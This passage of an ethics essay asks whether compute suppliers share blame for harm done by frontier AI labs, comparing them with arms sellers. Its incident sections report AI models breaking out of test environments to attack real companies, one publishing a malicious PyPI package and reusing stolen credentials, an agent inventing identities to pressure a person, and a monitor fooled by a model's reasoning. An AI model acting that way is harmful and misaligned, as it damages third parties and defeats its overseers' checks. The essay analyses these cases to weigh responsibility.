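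These are serious arguments, and governments that encourage AI development evidently accept something like them. But a benefit justifies only the risks needed to get it. A surgeon may operate on a patient who could die, but may not skip handwashing to save time. So even if building frontier models is acceptable in general, a lab can still be reckless by omitting precautions it could easily have taken.

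### The break-ins of 2026

Until recently, the claim that a lab might cause harm unintentionally was mostly a prediction. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In August, Meta said that one of its models had reached the internet during a security test and exploited a flaw in another company's service (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in testing by Irregular, a security firm it had hired.

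Anthropic has published the most about its own cases, which also happened in environments Irregular had built. The company searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents, then found a fourth in August. In each, the model's task was to break into a computer in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

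The model Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name. In its written reasoning, it identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed the package within an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, it usually continued the attack.

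Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September after further experiments. When Anthropic added clues to the Mythos 5 transcript that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and to "recklessness", meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

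These cases support the premise that a lab can cause harm it doesn't intend, since the harm was real and no person at Anthropic or Meta wanted it. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophes. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide their actions, and it believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented all four incidents.

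In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. One agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. This incident is harder to attribute to a faulty connection, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.

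When Anthropic calls Claude reckless, however, it is describing a pattern in the model's behaviour, not the lab's conduct. A supplier could share only in the recklessness of the people who built and tested the model, and they did not know that the internet connection was open. Before July 2026, leaving it open was at worst negligent. A lab that now ran such a test without checking the connection would be much closer to consciously disregarding a known risk.

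Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 is more relevant to whether a lab was reckless. Some early training exercises rewarded the model only if it accepted that it could not complete a task, instead of getting round a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic trained one version with these exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably made the model's behaviour worse.

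In this case, Anthropic gave up a precaution partly to get a better product. Given what it knew at the time, the decision looks more like a misjudgement than a gross departure from reasonable conduct, because the measured difference was small and the company had little evidence that the exercises worked. Anthropic says it won't accept this kind of compromise in more powerful models, so doing so again would be much harder to excuse.

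### Customers who mean to do harm

The claim that nobody intends the harm is also incomplete, because some of a lab's customers are criminals or spies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a spying operation that had used the company's models, and acknowledged that malicious users continually look for ways around its safeguards. O'Brien (2026), in *‘It’s here’*, reported that Google had disrupted a criminal group's attempt to use AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

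SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a later case, in which an attacker compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. After breaking into an organisation's cloud systems, the attacker built a set of AI agents from a coding chatbot and some written instructions. The agents dealt with technical problems without a human operator.

In cases like these, the person using the model intends the wrong, just as a violent police force does. The lab is in roughly the position of the arms seller, and the compute supplier is a step further back, like a firm that sells steel to a rifle factory. Kadish observes that each additional person whose decision is needed makes the harm less likely, until the original risk is too small to count as reckless.

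Even if only one user in a million is planning a serious crime, a lab with ten million users can expect to have about ten such users and is practically certain to have at least one. But telephone companies can make the same calculation, and hardly anyone considers them accomplices to every fraud that criminals arrange by phone. Whether a company shares in the harm depends on whether it takes reasonable steps against misuse.

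The lab is in a much better position than its compute supplier to take precautions against misuse, because it can see what users ask for and refuse to answer. Anthropic found, for instance, that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three break-ins it studied most closely. A cloud provider may see only that its chips are busy, so it would be unreasonable to blame it for failing to spot a particular hacker. The provider might still share some blame if it knew that the lab had hardly any safeguards and supplied it anyway. Deliberate misuse therefore shows that not all AI harm is accidental, but a compute supplier's share in that harm still depends mainly on whether the lab has been careless.

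### What suppliers know, and what would settle the question

Suppliers could not have known about the 2026 break-ins as they happened. Anthropic itself did not find a January break-in until August, and the first two victims it reached had noticed nothing. A supplier can know only what the lab publishes afterwards, and some of that is alarming. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A monitor meant to catch reckless behaviour flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic also calls aligning the extremely powerful models of the future "an unsolved technical challenge".

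A supplier that has read this knows that one lab's tests missed a serious fault, roughly how often the fault recurs in newer models, and which precaution the lab left out. That is probably enough to show that the supplier is aware of a risk, but it does not show that the risk of a catastrophe is substantial, since Anthropic gives no probability for one, or that the risk is unjustifiable. The same document describes new monitoring, better training and an agreement to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents.

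Relying on such documents has a perverse effect. The more openly a lab reports its failures, the more its suppliers know and the more blame they might share, while a secretive lab's suppliers can plead ignorance. Lepora and Goodin's account partly addresses this because it also covers people who *should* have known that they were contributing to a wrong. A supplier with a contract worth billions of dollars could easily ask a secretive lab what its tests had found, and would learn something even from a refusal to answer.

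Theories of complicity mostly agree that a supplier's blame depends on the lab's, so better theories would probably not settle the matter. It would help to know which precautions the lab considered, what it would have given up to take them, how much safer it thought they would make the model, and what other labs did in the same position. An outside investigator with access to confidential records and employees could find out much of this, and Anthropic's agreement with METR provides for both kinds of access. People would still disagree about how large a chance of catastrophe any benefit can justify, and no investigation of a single lab can resolve that.

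Some findings would be decisive without settling whether frontier AI is worth its risks. Suppose an investigator reported that a lab had known of a cheap, effective precaution against a grave danger and had left it out to release a model a few weeks earlier. Even people who think the benefits of frontier AI far outweigh its risks could agree that this was reckless. A supplier that read the report and kept renting the lab chips for its next model, with no sign that the lab had changed, would be in much the same position as the father who hands over his car keys.

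## Whether it matters that everyone is at risk, the seller included

An arms exporter mostly endangers people in other countries, whereas the disasters that most worry critics of frontier labs would kill a compute supplier's directors and their families along with everyone else. It is natural to feel that this makes the compute supplier less to blame.

That feeling mixes three separate facts: nobody can name the victims in advance, there would be a great many of them, and the seller would be among them. Each can be true without the others. The owners of a factory that poisons a river may endanger thousands of people they could never name, while living safely upstream themselves. A stunt pilot with one passenger shares the danger with just one person, whom the pilot can name.

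### Victims nobody can name

People will often spend far more to rescue one particular person than to prevent several deaths among strangers. Philosophers call the person in trouble an *identified* life and the strangers *statistical* lives. If identified lives matter more, arming a regime that persecutes a known group is worse than selling compute that might kill people no one can identify in advance.

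Frick (2015) defends a version of this priority in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018) sets out that version in detail in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* before attacking it. Frick starts from contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right only if it is justifiable to each person. Contractualists don't let the small complaints of many people add up to outweigh one person's large complaint. Frick adds that when an action is risky, the strength of a person's complaint depends on their chances beforehand, not on what happens to them.

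Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless a government chooses one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. The third cures 999,000 children and does nothing for 1,000 whom doctors can already name. Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first because a guardian who cared about only one child would choose it for that child. Afterwards, the government could still tell every family that it had done what was best for their child. If it used the third vaccine, it could not say this to the families of the 1,000 named children. Frick would therefore choose the first vaccine over the third, although the second and third would each lead to about 1,000 deaths.

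In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Jones will die underground without an expensive rescue. The same money would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent for each of 100 future miners, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, since none of the hundred has nearly as much to lose. With 1,000 future miners, the money would save about 20 lives, and Frick admits that here the theory goes too far and has to be supplemented with other principles.

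Rüger's main objection involves a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. The villain will either shoot at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will splinter and disfigure the hostages but not kill them. If everyone can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists spare Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. On Rüger's numbers, each hostage then has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at the weak box, so Frick's theory lets the hostage inside die. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make such a difference. It is also hard to see why a supplier should be less to blame for a death because it didn't know who would die.

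The debate also fits the worst AI disasters less well than it seems to. With the risky vaccine, officials can be practically certain that some children will die, but don't know which. With a disaster that would kill everyone, the supplier knows exactly who would die and doesn't know whether it will happen. The victims are nameless only in smaller disasters, such as an engineered pandemic that killed a few million people. (The 2026 break-ins had identifiable firms as victims, though nobody could have listed them beforehand.)

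*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska, 2025) gives a reason for favouring identified people. In its example, someone must either fire a revolver, with one bullet in its six chambers, at a person in front of them, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box. If the box is empty, whoever fires the gun endangers a real person to spare nobody, and could not justify that to the person. On this account, knowing who the victims are matters only as evidence that there is somebody to whom the risk-taker owes a justification.

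Everyone alive today is like the person facing the revolver, though their chance of being killed may be very small. People who may never be born are more like the box. So the distinction between identified and statistical lives does little to help a compute supplier, at least where the danger is to everybody.

### How much the numbers count

On a strict version of Frick's theory, the number of people at risk hardly matters. If eight billion people each face a one-in-a-million chance of death, each has the same complaint as if nobody else faced it. Few people can accept that, and Frick's concession about the mine suggests that Frick can't entirely accept it either. The philosopher Francis argues that it is sometimes right to protect many people from a small risk of serious harm rather than protect a few who would certainly suffer the same harm.

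The way a risk is spread may matter too. If a food additive gives each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying, its manufacturer can be practically certain that about 8,000 of them will die. A product with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody causes the same number of deaths on average, but will almost certainly kill nobody. Rüger thinks contractualists should consider how likely it is that anyone will die, which counts heavily against the additive and much less against the other product.

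But killing everyone would also prevent all future generations. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. Counting them would raise the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion. Häggström has some sympathy with this reasoning but considers it an impractical detour, since a danger to everyone now alive is reason enough to worry.

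Whichever consideration is stronger, a large number of potential victims can hardly count in the seller's favour. Control Arms already allows for this by reading "overriding risk" to include how grave the harm would be.

### Can a sale insult everybody?

An arms sale may wrong people in a way that doesn't depend on how many the weapons kill. Christensen calls this *expressed harm* and uses it to answer the inconsequence argument. People suffer expressed harm when they reasonably perceive that somebody gives their interests too little weight, whether or not that person does. In Christensen's example, Carol turns down an invitation to Fay's birthday party because she will be on holiday. Two of Carol's friends from church have recently made homophobic remarks to Fay, so Fay takes the refusal as a snub and is hurt, though Carol meant no insult.

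Expressed harms add up across suppliers, but deliveries of weapons don't. If Britain sells a police force the tear gas it needs, the United States doesn't supply that gas too. But both countries can offer to sell it, or invite the police to an arms fair, and each offer is a further insult to the people the police will use the gas on.

On this account, the seller need not single out a group, but the victims must know about the sale, be hurt by it, and have good reason to see it as disregard for them. A dissident who hears that Britain has invited the secret police to an arms fair in London meets all these conditions. Most people have never heard of any particular compute contract, so it can't have hurt them in this way. Those who have heard of one have less reason to see it as disregard for them, because the sale endangers the children of the seller's directors as much as their own. The seller's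 exposure therefore matters here, since contempt usually means counting other people's interests for less than one's own.

Some of the insult remains, however. Christensen's victims resent the impression that the exporter would have sold the weapons whatever harm the weapons were likely to do. Someone who believes advanced AI could kill them could reasonably form the same impression on learning that a cloud provider signed a huge contract without asking about the lab's safety tests.

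Christensen thinks exporters could sometimes cancel the insult. Carol can apologise to Fay and suggest another meeting, and Britain could have given much of its tear-gas money to Hong Kong's democracy movement. A compute supplier might publish the conditions under which it would refuse to supply a lab, and then refuse one. But Christensen warns that an exporter's past refusals prove little, because it may have made them for selfish reasons. A supplier that would die in the same disaster will always have a selfish reason to refuse. If the danger is real, the risk of death matters much more than the resentment of a worried minority, so expressed harm adds little to the case against the sale. If there is no danger, expressed harm hardly applies.

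### Risks that people impose on one another

Drivers accept some danger from other drivers, partly because they create the same danger themselves. Fletcher (1972) argues in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that this idea explains much of accident law. Victims have a right to compensation if their injury results from a *nonreciprocal* risk, meaning one greater in degree, and different in kind, than the risks they impose on the person who injured them. The underlying principle is that everyone has a right to the most security compatible with the same security for everyone else.

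In a famous English case, water from a new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay, although it was the contractors who had been careless. The miners had created no comparable danger for the owner. Fletcher thinks the result would have been different in textile country, where everybody had reservoirs and each endangered the rest. Similarly, people must pay for damage done by their wild animals but usually not by ordinary pets, because most people have pets, children or friends who create some risk for the neighbours.

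One of Fletcher's own examples counts against a defence that compute suppliers might offer, that they too belong to a community of shared risk. Under the American rules Fletcher describes, a pilot whose plane crashes into a house must pay for the damage even if nobody was careless, but a pilot who collides with another plane must pay only if negligent. The two pilots endanger each other, whereas people in houses don't endanger planes. The pilot who crashes into the house was in far more danger than anyone on the ground and will probably die too, but the risk still isn't reciprocal, because exposing oneself to a danger is different from being exposed to it by someone else.

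Nvidia's directors are like a pilot flying over houses, who could die in a crash but imposes a risk on the people below that they don't impose on him. A Bolivian farmer sells nothing that might kill the directors, so Nvidia imposes a nonreciprocal risk on the farmer, even if all the directors would die in the same disaster. Two companies that both supply frontier labs do impose similar risks on each other, so neither could complain much about the other, but this doesn't excuse the risks they impose on everyone else.

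The compute seller also gains far more than most bystanders. Fletcher's test leaves this out because it covers only the risks. The rival approach, which Fletcher calls the paradigm of reasonableness, depends on whether a risk's total benefits exceed its total harms, not on who receives them. Yet the distribution of the gains surely affects whether it is fair to say "we are all taking this risk together." That would sound reasonable if everyone stood to be cured of cancer, but much less so when the supplier's shareholders get billions of dollars and the farmer gets little or nothing.

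Fletcher allows people to impose nonreciprocal risks as long as they compensate those they injure, because society often needs the activities that create these risks. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* observes that people often treat compensation as a necessary part of the justification for useful but dangerous activities. Fletcher's compromise works for an AI accident that leaves survivors, but if an accident killed everyone, nobody could pay or receive compensation. Someone could argue that the supplier must then pay people in advance or not take the risk at all, but that would go beyond Fletcher's argument, which was about accidents that leave someone alive to sue.

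### What the seller's own exposure proves

Häggström imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would treat the driver's own risk as a reason to agree.

People who mention that the seller is also at risk may mean that this risk shows the seller is sincere, makes the seller careful, or amounts to consent. The evidence for each of these claims is different.

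A director who wanted to live would hardly sign a contract that they expected to kill everyone. Signing is therefore fairly good evidence that they think a catastrophe unlikely, but it doesn't show that they are right. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but their report called for more work on the subject. The Manhattan Project exploded the bomb anyway. The physicists would have died with everybody else, and nobody doubts that they were sincere. The danger turned out not to exist, but as Häggström points out, the people in charge didn't know that.

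Going ahead also doesn't show that a person thinks the risk is negligible. According to Häggström, Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, and Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Both run labs, not suppliers, but their own exposure to the danger hasn't stopped them.

To see how much self-interest would restrain a supplier, suppose that a sale of compute adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The probability is invented, since nobody knows the real one. The sale would add 8,000 expected deaths, but each of the supplier's directors would face only a one-in-a-million added risk of dying, roughly that of driving a few hundred miles.

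| Added chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | One director's added risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a hundred | 80 million | The taxi jumping the bridge |
| One in a million | 8,000 | A few hundred miles by car |
| One in a trillion | 0.008 | About half a metre by car |

Suppose the sale earns $8 billion in profit, a dollar for every person alive, and each of the company's ten directors would want $1,000 to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death. (This is a cautious figure, since many people take a similar risk for much less when they drive several hundred miles.) The board would then want $10,000 in total. Including 40,000 employees at the same rate raises the total to about $40 million, still a tiny fraction of the profit. But if everyone in the world wanted only $2 each, the total would be $16 billion, twice the profit. A board that considered only its own members' safety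 would still approve the sale.

A director might care far more about the end of humanity than about their own death, and this could well stop the sale. But the director would then be acting out of concern for other people, and would have the same reason to refuse if they lived safely on another planet. Self-interest becomes a serious restraint only when the risk is large, as it is in the taxi. It is also weaker when a supplier makes many decisions one at a time. A thousand sales like this one would add about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, or eight million expected deaths, but no single sale would look more dangerous to the board than a long drive. Häggström makes a similar point about the release of new models. If each release carried a 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen.

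If the added chance were far smaller, the objection to the sale would mostly disappear. At one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths is less than a hundredth of one person, and a company's delivery vans are probably more dangerous. Häggström notes that even crossing the street carries some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and people still cross. At one in a million, he thinks the 8,000 expected deaths deserve very serious weight, but he won't call the risk forbidden on that basis alone, because philosophers have long disagreed about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

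The sale might also lower other risks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. If the compute in the example also helped a lab prevent pandemics, and so cut the chance of extinction from disease by two in a million, the sale would save 8,000 lives on average. Because everyone shares the same fate, the sale would improve everyone's chances of survival, including the farmer's, and the supplier could justify it to each person as Frick's government justifies the risky vaccine. But the supplier would need evidence that this particular lab was likely to reduce the other danger, not just a general hope that AI will be useful.

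**Consent.** A director who accepts a risk consents for only one of the eight billion people who would bear it. The taxi driver in Häggström's example asks the passengers, but it isn't clear how a company could ask everyone on Earth. If each person had a veto, as a patient does before an operation, no large project could ever go ahead. With anything less, some people would face the danger without having agreed to it. Häggström therefore looks to collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks nothing like this has happened, and that polls, at least in the West, suggest most people would rather slow down.

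### Weapons whose effects nobody can confine

Some weapons also have effects that can't be confined to their targets. Christensen's main examples are nerve gas, which can drift far from the battlefield, and land mines, which go on killing people long after a war ends. Christensen thinks depleted uranium ammunition may be another example, because it releases particles that can travel far and last for decades.

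For most weapons, Christensen asks who is buying, but for weapons such as nerve gas, the main question is whether anyone may use them, and so whether anyone should make them. If nobody may use a weapon, nobody may sell it either, because the seller would be enabling a wrong and profiting from it. A peaceful democracy with an excellent human rights record is no more entitled to buy nerve gas than a dictatorship is.

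This argument suits a danger to everyone better than the rules on oppressive regimes do. If no lab could control the effects of an extremely powerful model, a good safety record would not qualify a lab to buy the compute to train it. The comparison with arms gives another reason not to give much weight to the seller's own risk. Soldiers who release poison gas may die from it if the wind changes, and hardly anyone thinks this makes gas more acceptable.

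Nerve gas kills when it works as intended, whereas a frontier model would cause a catastrophe only if something went wrong or somebody misused it. Chips and data centres can also be controlled. To rule out the sale because everyone is at risk, a critic would first have to show that nobody may train the model. If that were true, the supplier would have to refuse every customer compute for that training run, but it could still rent the same labs chips to run their existing, safer models.

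### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be an estimate of how much a particular sale adds to the risk. Even a selfish board should refuse a sale that adds a risk of one in a hundred, and almost nobody would object to a sale that adds a risk of one in a trillion. Between those extremes, an estimate accurate only to within a factor of a thousand would still often change the decision about whether to sell.

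Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and doubts that their present tests can show this. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Anthropic's pre-release checks have since missed a serious fault in one of its models. A supplier could at least ask the lab for its estimate of the risk and the reasons for it, then have somebody outside the lab examine them.

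It would also help to know who benefits. If a sale made everyone safer overall, contractualists who think like Frick could accept it without adding together different people's complaints. If it slightly increased everyone's danger and mostly enriched shareholders, these contractualists would have to ask what the farmer got in return for a risk comparable to that of a long drive. For many people, a cheap and effective new medicine might well be enough to justify that risk.

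## Whether it matters that the buyers are mostly private firms at home

An arms company needs its government's permission to supply a foreign army, but a cloud provider generally needs no one's permission to supply a lab in its own country. One could defend this difference on the grounds that arms rules exist because weapons go abroad, whereas a government can regulate a lab at home directly, without the seller's help. This defence depends on arms mostly crossing borders and compute mostly not crossing them. It also depends on governments actually regulating the labs, which is more doubtful.

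### Who buys arms and who buys chips

The world's 100 largest arms companies earned a record $766 billion from arms and military services in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026). That total includes sales to military customers at home and abroad, as Xinhua's *World's top arms makers post record revenues of 766 bln USD* (2026) explains. The international trade is much smaller, at least $138 billion in 2022 according to SIPRI's *Financial value of the global arms trade*. Defence-industry.eu reported that the top 100 companies earned $597 billion that year, so the trade was equal to about 23 percent of their revenue.

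The estimate of $138 billion for the arms trade is rough, and the true value is probably higher. Governments disagree about what counts as arms, and China publishes no figures. Where SIPRI can find only the value of a country's export licences, it counts half that value. It doubles Canada's figure because Canadian statistics leave out exports to the United States, which Canadian officials say are more than half of the total. Even if the trade were worth twice the estimate, the arms industry would still make most of its money at home.

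Arms companies and compute suppliers both seem to sell mainly in their own countries, but to different kinds of customer. An American arms company's biggest customer at home is usually the Pentagon. When the Pentagon buys a missile, a government has decided that it should have one, and when a foreign army buys the missile, a government has licensed the export. Officials don't always judge well, and SIPRI (2026) observes that exporting states sometimes supply arms even when this seems to contradict their own policies. Still, someone in public office has considered the buyer. A cloud provider can sign a contract with a private lab when no official has considered whether the lab should have the chips. The fact that arms companies need no export licence to sell at home is therefore a weak defence for compute suppliers.

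The table shows where Nvidia's chip revenue comes from, using its filing for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026 and the annual figures in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*.

| Headquarters of Nvidia's customer | Year to January 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $149.6 billion (69%) | $60.1 billion (62%) |
| Taiwan | $42.3 billion (20%) | $27.0 billion (28%) |
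| China, including Hong Kong | $19.7 billion (9%) | $7.9 billion (8%) |
| Elsewhere | $4.3 billion (2%) | $1.3 billion (1%) |

Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the next quarter, which ended in October. That is not far below SIPRI's minimum figure for a whole year of the international arms trade.

The table records where Nvidia's direct customers have their headquarters, and Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere else. Nvidia would record a sale to Taiwan if a Taiwanese manufacturer bought a chip and built it into a server for an American cloud company, even if that company installed the server in Malaysia and rented it to a lab in London.

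The table may understate how much compute stays in the United States, because many of the servers that Taiwanese companies build presumably end up in American data centres. It may also overstate the amount, since American cloud companies have data centres and customers abroad. The figure for China is especially hard to interpret. Nvidia earned $7.9 billion that quarter from customers with Chinese headquarters, of which chips shipped under the H200 licences brought in less than $0.9 billion, or under 1 percent of its data-centre revenue. The rest may include gaming chips, or parts for servers that Chinese manufacturers build for somebody else.

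One unnamed direct customer provided about $15 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter, or 16 percent. Over the six months to July, three customers provided 44 percent. They could be cloud companies or the manufacturers that assemble their servers, since both buy directly from Nvidia. Most compute probably goes to private firms in the supplier's own country, but applying a rule about end use would require knowing where the user is, and Nvidia's accounts don't show that.

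### Why arms rules attach to borders

An exporting state can't search a foreign buyer's barracks or put the buyer's officers on trial. The export licence is its last reliable chance to prevent misuse, so the state has to predict what the buyer will do. If an Ohio police force misuses rifles from an Ohio factory, American courts can try the officers, and the state can take the rifles away.

A lab in San Francisco is like the police force in this respect. If the law allows it, a government can demand the lab's test results, send inspectors, order it to stop training a model and prosecute its directors for lying. It can do all this long after the lab has received the chips, and can revise its demands as it learns more. A supplier can refuse to sell, or cut off a customer that rents, but it can't make the lab tell it anything. This suggests that a regulator has the main duty to control a domestic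 lab, and that the supplier's duty is mostly to obey the regulator and answer its questions honestly.

Governments can also do technical work that a supplier's sales department can't. In July 2026 British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and published their assessment a week after the model's release. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the testers gave the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program, while the best closed models managed it for about 20 of the flaws on average.

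Sellers sometimes have to check buyers in their own country, though. American gun shops have to run background checks on their customers because the police can't keep watch on tens of millions of gun owners. There are only a few frontier labs, and everybody knows where they are, so a regulator could watch them directly. If it does, seller checks are less necessary for labs than for gun buyers.

A domestic sale can also endanger people in other countries. The EU's clear-risk test makes European officials consider people who live under a foreign buyer's power and have no vote in Europe. An American regulator has less reason to consider a farmer in Bolivia. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Nearly everyone else therefore depends on a regulator that doesn't answer to them. Rules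 that protect Americans will also protect the farmer from a catastrophe that would kill Americans too, but they may not guard against a hacking tool whose victims would mostly be foreign companies.

### What the law required of the labs in 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everybody. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning. The reported reason for the order was the models' ability to find serious flaws in widely used software.

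The US government can therefore act very quickly against a lab at home. But it used an export control, which determined who could use finished models and did not regulate how Anthropic trained or tested them. The break-in at Hugging Face the next month didn't depend on any foreign customer. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus on the terms of model releases and neglect how labs deploy and contain models, which is where this failure occurred. A supplier would have trouble filling that gap by itself, because a cloud provider can see data leaving its machines but can't easily tell that the lab thinks the machines are isolated.

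American law regulates the labs' own conduct fairly lightly. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, but they don't need the state's permission to train a model.

Congress was still considering broader rules in the autumn. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not have required evaluators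 to have a licence. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic agreed to rewrite that wording.

An Indian company that wants to run a reactor has to satisfy the government before it starts. Under Anthropic's draft, a lab could go ahead unless the government proved in court that disaster was close. That would be very hard to prove before a training run, when even the lab doesn't know what the model will be able to do. So a supplier could hardly treat the government's inaction under such a law as a finding that the lab was safe.

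The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. For American labs, they work rather like import controls, because the Commission can keep a model out of Europe but can't stop a training run in Virginia.

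It is also unclear whether these powers cover the 2026 break-ins. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that the labs' security tests were exempt, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Their argument is more plausible for a model not yet available outside the lab than for one already on sale. Critics can reply that a test that ends inside a real company's database has taken place in the real world, and the labs can answer that they never meant to test anything there. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

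If the lawyers are right, European law will mostly not apply to a model until the lab releases it. Much of what worries critics happens earlier, while the lab is training and testing the model on the supplier's chips.

### American checks on cloud customers

The United States has also considered making cloud providers check their customers, but mostly their foreign ones. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that were training a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. A provider would have had to report a French start-up training such a model, but not an American company training a much larger one.

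Later measures also distinguish between foreign and domestic use. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips over the internet. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on identifying end users covers data centres overseas.

This pattern doesn't show that officials think American labs are safe. The 2024 proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers, which are for dealing with foreign threats, and export law covers exports. An administration can use both without a new law from Congress. Existing powers over what an American company does with an American computer are much harder to find.

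American politicians have tried to regulate compute at home, but the rules that would have involved suppliers most directly have failed. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government, and made owners of the largest computing clusters report the clusters' locations. Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. California's legislature voted in 2024 to make data-centre operators check any customer renting enough compute to train a very large model, but the governor vetoed the bill.

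### Suppliers that pay for the customer's chips

By late July 2026 Nvidia, the largest supplier, held $99 billion of equity investments and had committed another $25 billion, in AI developers among others. If a regulator is responsible for the labs, a supplier might say that it only sells to them and leaves their conduct to the authorities, but Nvidia's investments make it much more involved than that.

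In August Nvidia also agreed to guarantee part of the rent and power payments for an OpenAI data centre in Pike County, Ohio. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia may have to pay up to $105 billion in total. In return, the site will contain almost nothing but Nvidia's equipment. The guarantees will take effect in stages as the buildings open, starting in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, and will end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia explains that AI developers want more computing power than they can finance, because they lack the credit to sign such long contracts.

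A guarantor can set conditions that an ordinary seller can't. Banks often refuse to lend on a building unless the owner insures it, and Nvidia could similarly make a guarantee depend on a lab's safety tests. But the guarantee also means that Nvidia might lose billions of dollars if an accident ruined OpenAI, or if a regulator stopped OpenAI's work for so long that it couldn't pay the rent. Nvidia therefore has reason to want OpenAI to be careful, but also to want regulators to leave it alone.

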